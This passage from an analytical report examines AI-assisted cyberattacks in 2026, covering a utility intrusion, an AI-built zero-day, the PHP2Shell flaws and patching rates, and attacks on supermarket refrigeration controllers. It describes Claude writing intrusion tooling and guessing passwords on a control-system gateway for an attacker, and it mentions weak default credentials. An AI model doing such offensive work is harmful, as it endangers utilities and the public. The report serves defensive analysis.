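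Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as mapping networks and collecting passwords, and kept revising it as parts failed. A separate program for controlling infected machines went from a basic version to a polished one in two days. Dragos estimates that such work normally takes days or weeks. Dragos found no new techniques, only well-known ones that the attacker could apply much faster.

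While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between control systems and office computers. It identified the server as a valuable target without any instruction about such systems. The login page asked only for a password. Claude read the maker's documentation, compiled a list of default and utility-related passwords, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

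However the attacker first got into the office network, the attempt on the control systems involved no known unpatched flaw, and a firmware update would not have made the password harder to guess. AI shortened the work, since the attacker reached the gateway without knowing what one was. Changing the default password limited the damage, and a utility that had kept it might have lost control of the gateway. Dragos concludes that owners need monitoring as well as prevention. The attack supports this advice, because a burst of failed logins is easy to detect.

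### Google's report of May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but mistakes in their implementation probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix, and writes that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

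Faster patching could not have helped. A flaw of this kind removes only the second login check, though, so an attacker would normally still need a password. Owners who kept the tool off the internet would have been safer still.

Agarwal cites another finding from the same report that is more relevant to legacy systems. State-linked groups were asking AI models to search device firmware and protocol software for flaws that let an attacker run code without logging in. Agarwal notes that libIEC61850 is the same kind of code. No real attack appears to have been publicly linked to a flaw found this way. If such a search succeeds, only owners of devices that are still supported will eventually get a fix.

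The closest match to the feared combination of AI and slow patching is an operation that Google and Mandiant reported in November 2026. The operation no longer needed a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. This one case shows that attackers can do this outside the laboratory, but not how often they succeed.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites. In the first, a web request makes PHP run out of memory while it is setting up its data, and PHP's clean-up code then treats the unfinished data as complete. The second lets data left over from one request affect the next. In some configurations, either flaw could let someone without a password take over the server.

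AI sped up the search for these flaws. The faulty code dates from 2012 or earlier, and PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years without treating it as urgent, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware). In August 2026 the security companies Calif and Wiz each found the flaws with the help of AI models. *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a Czech article on Lupa.cz sponsored by the hosting company Webglobe, cites a count of three independent teams reaching the same result within about five weeks. An attacker could probably have done the same.

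The planned release went wrong. Most of the times below come from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by a company that filters web traffic.

| Date in October 2026 | Days after the fix | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | −4 | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October | −1 | The CVE numbers leak, and Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 UTC | 0 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
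| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | 0 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases files containing the fix too early |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | 0 | PHP releases the fix officially |
| 23 October | 2 | Attackers begin a campaign that breaks into 25 servers |
| 24 October | 3 | First confirmed break-in to a decoy server |
| 26 October | 5 | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV catalog |

The time to exploit for PHP2Shell was minus four days, measured from the attempt on 17 October, but no confirmed victim dates from before the fix. Palo Alto Networks' research team first reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell to breach a European government, then withdrew the claim, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Cases like this lower the average time to exploit, even though owners who patched at once were probably safe.

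Counts of attempted attacks were just as misleading. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, recorded millions of attempts. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell. The senders had labeled about a third of those requests as defensive checks. Webglobe recorded thousands of suspicious requests, but none matched the exploit method known at the time.

#### The confirmed break-ins

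The security company Dream found the campaign that began on 23 October. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. The firewalls had an outdated operating system, and their owners had left the management pages open to the internet. The attackers took full control of each machine in less than 15 minutes by combining PHP2Shell with Fragnesia, a Linux flaw disclosed in May. Within hours of breaking into one firewall at an organisation linked to the US government, they were attacking the system that manages the organisation's user accounts.

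This campaign exploited a deployment gap, most clearly through the older flaw, Fragnesia. Fragnesia had been public for five months, and a firewall patched against it would have blocked the step to full control. It is not publicly known whether AI helped write the attackers' exploit.

Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said that many of the public exploits were "vibe coded", meaning that people had asked an AI to write them, and that most did not work reliably on real systems (TechRadar, *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, 2026). To run code, an attacker has to get past address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's parts at different places in memory each time it starts. Perkal expected the exploits to improve.

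About three weeks after the fix, there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. On 3 December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

#### How fast owners patched

The difficulty of the exploit probably did more than quick patching to keep the number of victims low. A week after the fix, Censys counted 32.5 million PHP services reporting a vulnerable version and 11.2 million reporting a fixed one. The true number of vulnerable services may be lower, since some Linux suppliers add the fix without changing the version number, but attackers still had plenty of targets.

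IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same fix came out for everyone on the same day and the only difference was who was responsible for installing it.

| Who installs PHP updates | Sites showing the fix after 2 days | After 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company (five networks) | 95.6% | 96.4% |
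| Server's owner (four cloud providers) | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Sites on PHP 5.4 to 8.1, whoever runs them | not given | 2.8% |

The cloud figures are minimums because IPinfo could not detect fixes that left the version number unchanged, and the sample excludes the fastest owners, whose sites already showed a fixed version on 22 October. But a difference of more than 70 percentage points is too large for these problems to explain. Two thirds of the cloud sites that did not change were at least four releases behind before the flaw became public.

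The last row covers 265,141 sites on old versions. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, PHP published only a source code change and no new release. It published nothing for older versions. Sites that applied the change by hand would not show up in the count. Webglobe protected even its oldest versions. It updated the supported versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours, and the same evening installed fixes that Ondřej Surý, who maintains PHP packages, had adapted for versions back to 5.6. For older versions, it wrote its own fixes and spent the next day installing them. A machine past end of support can get a fix quickly if someone skilled is responsible for it and the source code is public, which is rarely true of a scanner or a relay.

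Owners who could not patch took their sites offline, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had advised. The Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services did so, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws. Many Dutch hospital websites also went down, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026). These shutdowns probably prevented some break-ins, but they also caused much of the disruption the public noticed.

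#### Damage that may appear later

Some victims may not know they were attacked, because one form of the attack could read a server's memory without running any code, and so left no malicious file to find. That memory can contain passwords and keys from other people's requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an opinion piece, argues that many organisations closed the incident too early, since patching does not change passwords that attackers have already taken. If criminals use one of those passwords in 2027, investigators will probably record the breach as a case of stolen credentials.

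Owners also had less than a month to recover before PHP released another round of critical fixes, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Version 8.5.13 alone closed 18 flaws with CVE numbers, and PHP's developers considered some of them as dangerous as PHP2Shell.

### The supermarket refrigerators

Some 700 French stores lost food in the refrigeration attack of 11 October, and similar incidents followed in ten other European countries in early November. Both figures come from Dark Reading, as cited in Playtech.ro's *Atacurile cibernetice asupra supermarketurilor din Europa au provocat pierderi*. Danfoss had fixed known flaws in the newer controllers, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used those flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026). The attackers may not have needed them, because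 on some controllers the default username was "admin" and the default password was the current date.

Specialists thought the attackers who raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets had most likely used traditional methods against devices that did not need to be online. AI could make it cheap to exploit unpatched flaws instead. Claroty said it had reproduced the Danfoss flaws in 28 minutes for $6, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*. An attacker could then have used those flaws to get into a controller without the fix, even if its default password had been changed.

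French owners kept disconnecting controllers after the first few days. A month after the attack, IPinfo counted 131 Danfoss dashboards in France, about a tenth of the number before the attack. When researchers published six more flaws in the newer controllers on 11 November, the French count fell only to 125. The remaining owners had already ignored a far more visible warning, so it is not surprising that few of them responded to another advisory.

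### What the breach statistics add

Individual cases show little about how common these attacks are. Verizon's 2026 report found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw, up from 20% in the previous year's report. If the number of breaches that began in other ways stayed constant, the number that began with an exploit rose by about 80%. But the sample of contributing organisations changes from year to year, and Mandiant had reported 33% in its investigations a year earlier. Pesoli and colleagues cite both the 20% and 33% figures.

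Like Verizon's patching figures, the 31% predates the strongest models. It also includes zero-days, so it does not measure the harm from slow patching alone. That harm could still be greater than the figure suggests if some breaches attributed to stolen passwords began with an exploit.

### Two forecasts and how to test them

Pesoli and colleagues argue that repair is becoming the bottleneck, citing figures from Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6's search of Firefox in early 2026 produced 112 reports, which led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities. They estimate that checking that many reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 in expert time. Attackers choose the easiest reliable way in, which is often a stolen password, so easier flaw-finding doesn't translate directly into more break-ins. Complete attacks on well-protected targets also remain expensive. In 2024 one broker offered $5–7 million for a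 working iPhone zero-day.

The opposing view is that attacks are about to multiply, especially on legacy systems. Pesoli and colleagues attribute a general version of this view to practitioners who warn of an "AI Vulnerability Storm", and Murphy and Stone apply it to trailing-edge organisations. The two views differ mainly on whether a shortage of exploits and skilled people has been holding attackers back. If it has, easier access to exploits will lead attackers to target old machines they used to leave alone. It will change less if passwords were always enough to get in.

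| What to watch | If repair is the bottleneck | If attacks on legacy systems multiply | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flaws waiting for a fix | The queue keeps growing | The queue matters less, since old systems get no fix anyway | Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported |
| First known attacks on flaws more than a year old | Little change | A steep rise | 320 in all of 2025, 148 in the first half of 2026 |
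| Share of breaches that begin with an exploit | Passwords remain a strong rival | A continuing rise | 31%, before the strongest models |
| Typical victims | Organisations behind on recent fixes | Small organisations that attackers used to ignore | Small water systems and supermarkets, but often through weak passwords or exposed devices |

The first row fits the repair argument well, and the volume of work has grown since. According to IPinfo, more than 17,000 new flaws were published in each of October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025. The second row counts against a surge, at least up to June, because attackers were turning to old flaws no faster than in 2025.

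PHP2Shell doesn't fully support either side. Millions of servers stayed vulnerable for weeks, which is consistent with the repair argument, but few owners are known to have been harmed. Conditions were ideal for a surge in attacks, with worldwide publicity, a huge number of unsupported machines and AI models that could write exploit code, yet no surge came within three weeks. The difficulty of the flaws helped prevent one, and safeguards on the strongest models may have too, but the next flaw in widely used software may be easier to exploit.

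Attacks on legacy systems became more visible in 2026. The July attacks on US water utilities and the October attacks on refrigerators caused physical disruption in many places at once. But the attackers mostly seem to have needed an exposed device and a weak login rather than a new exploit, and there is little evidence that AI explains their timing. Faster patching alone would leave owners open to this easier kind of attack.

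A surge that began in the autumn of 2026 would barely show in the statistics yet. VulnCheck's latest half-year count stops in June. If Verizon keeps the same reporting period, its next report will cover November 2025 to October 2026. That includes the first six months after Mythos Preview but only the first ten days after the PHP fix.
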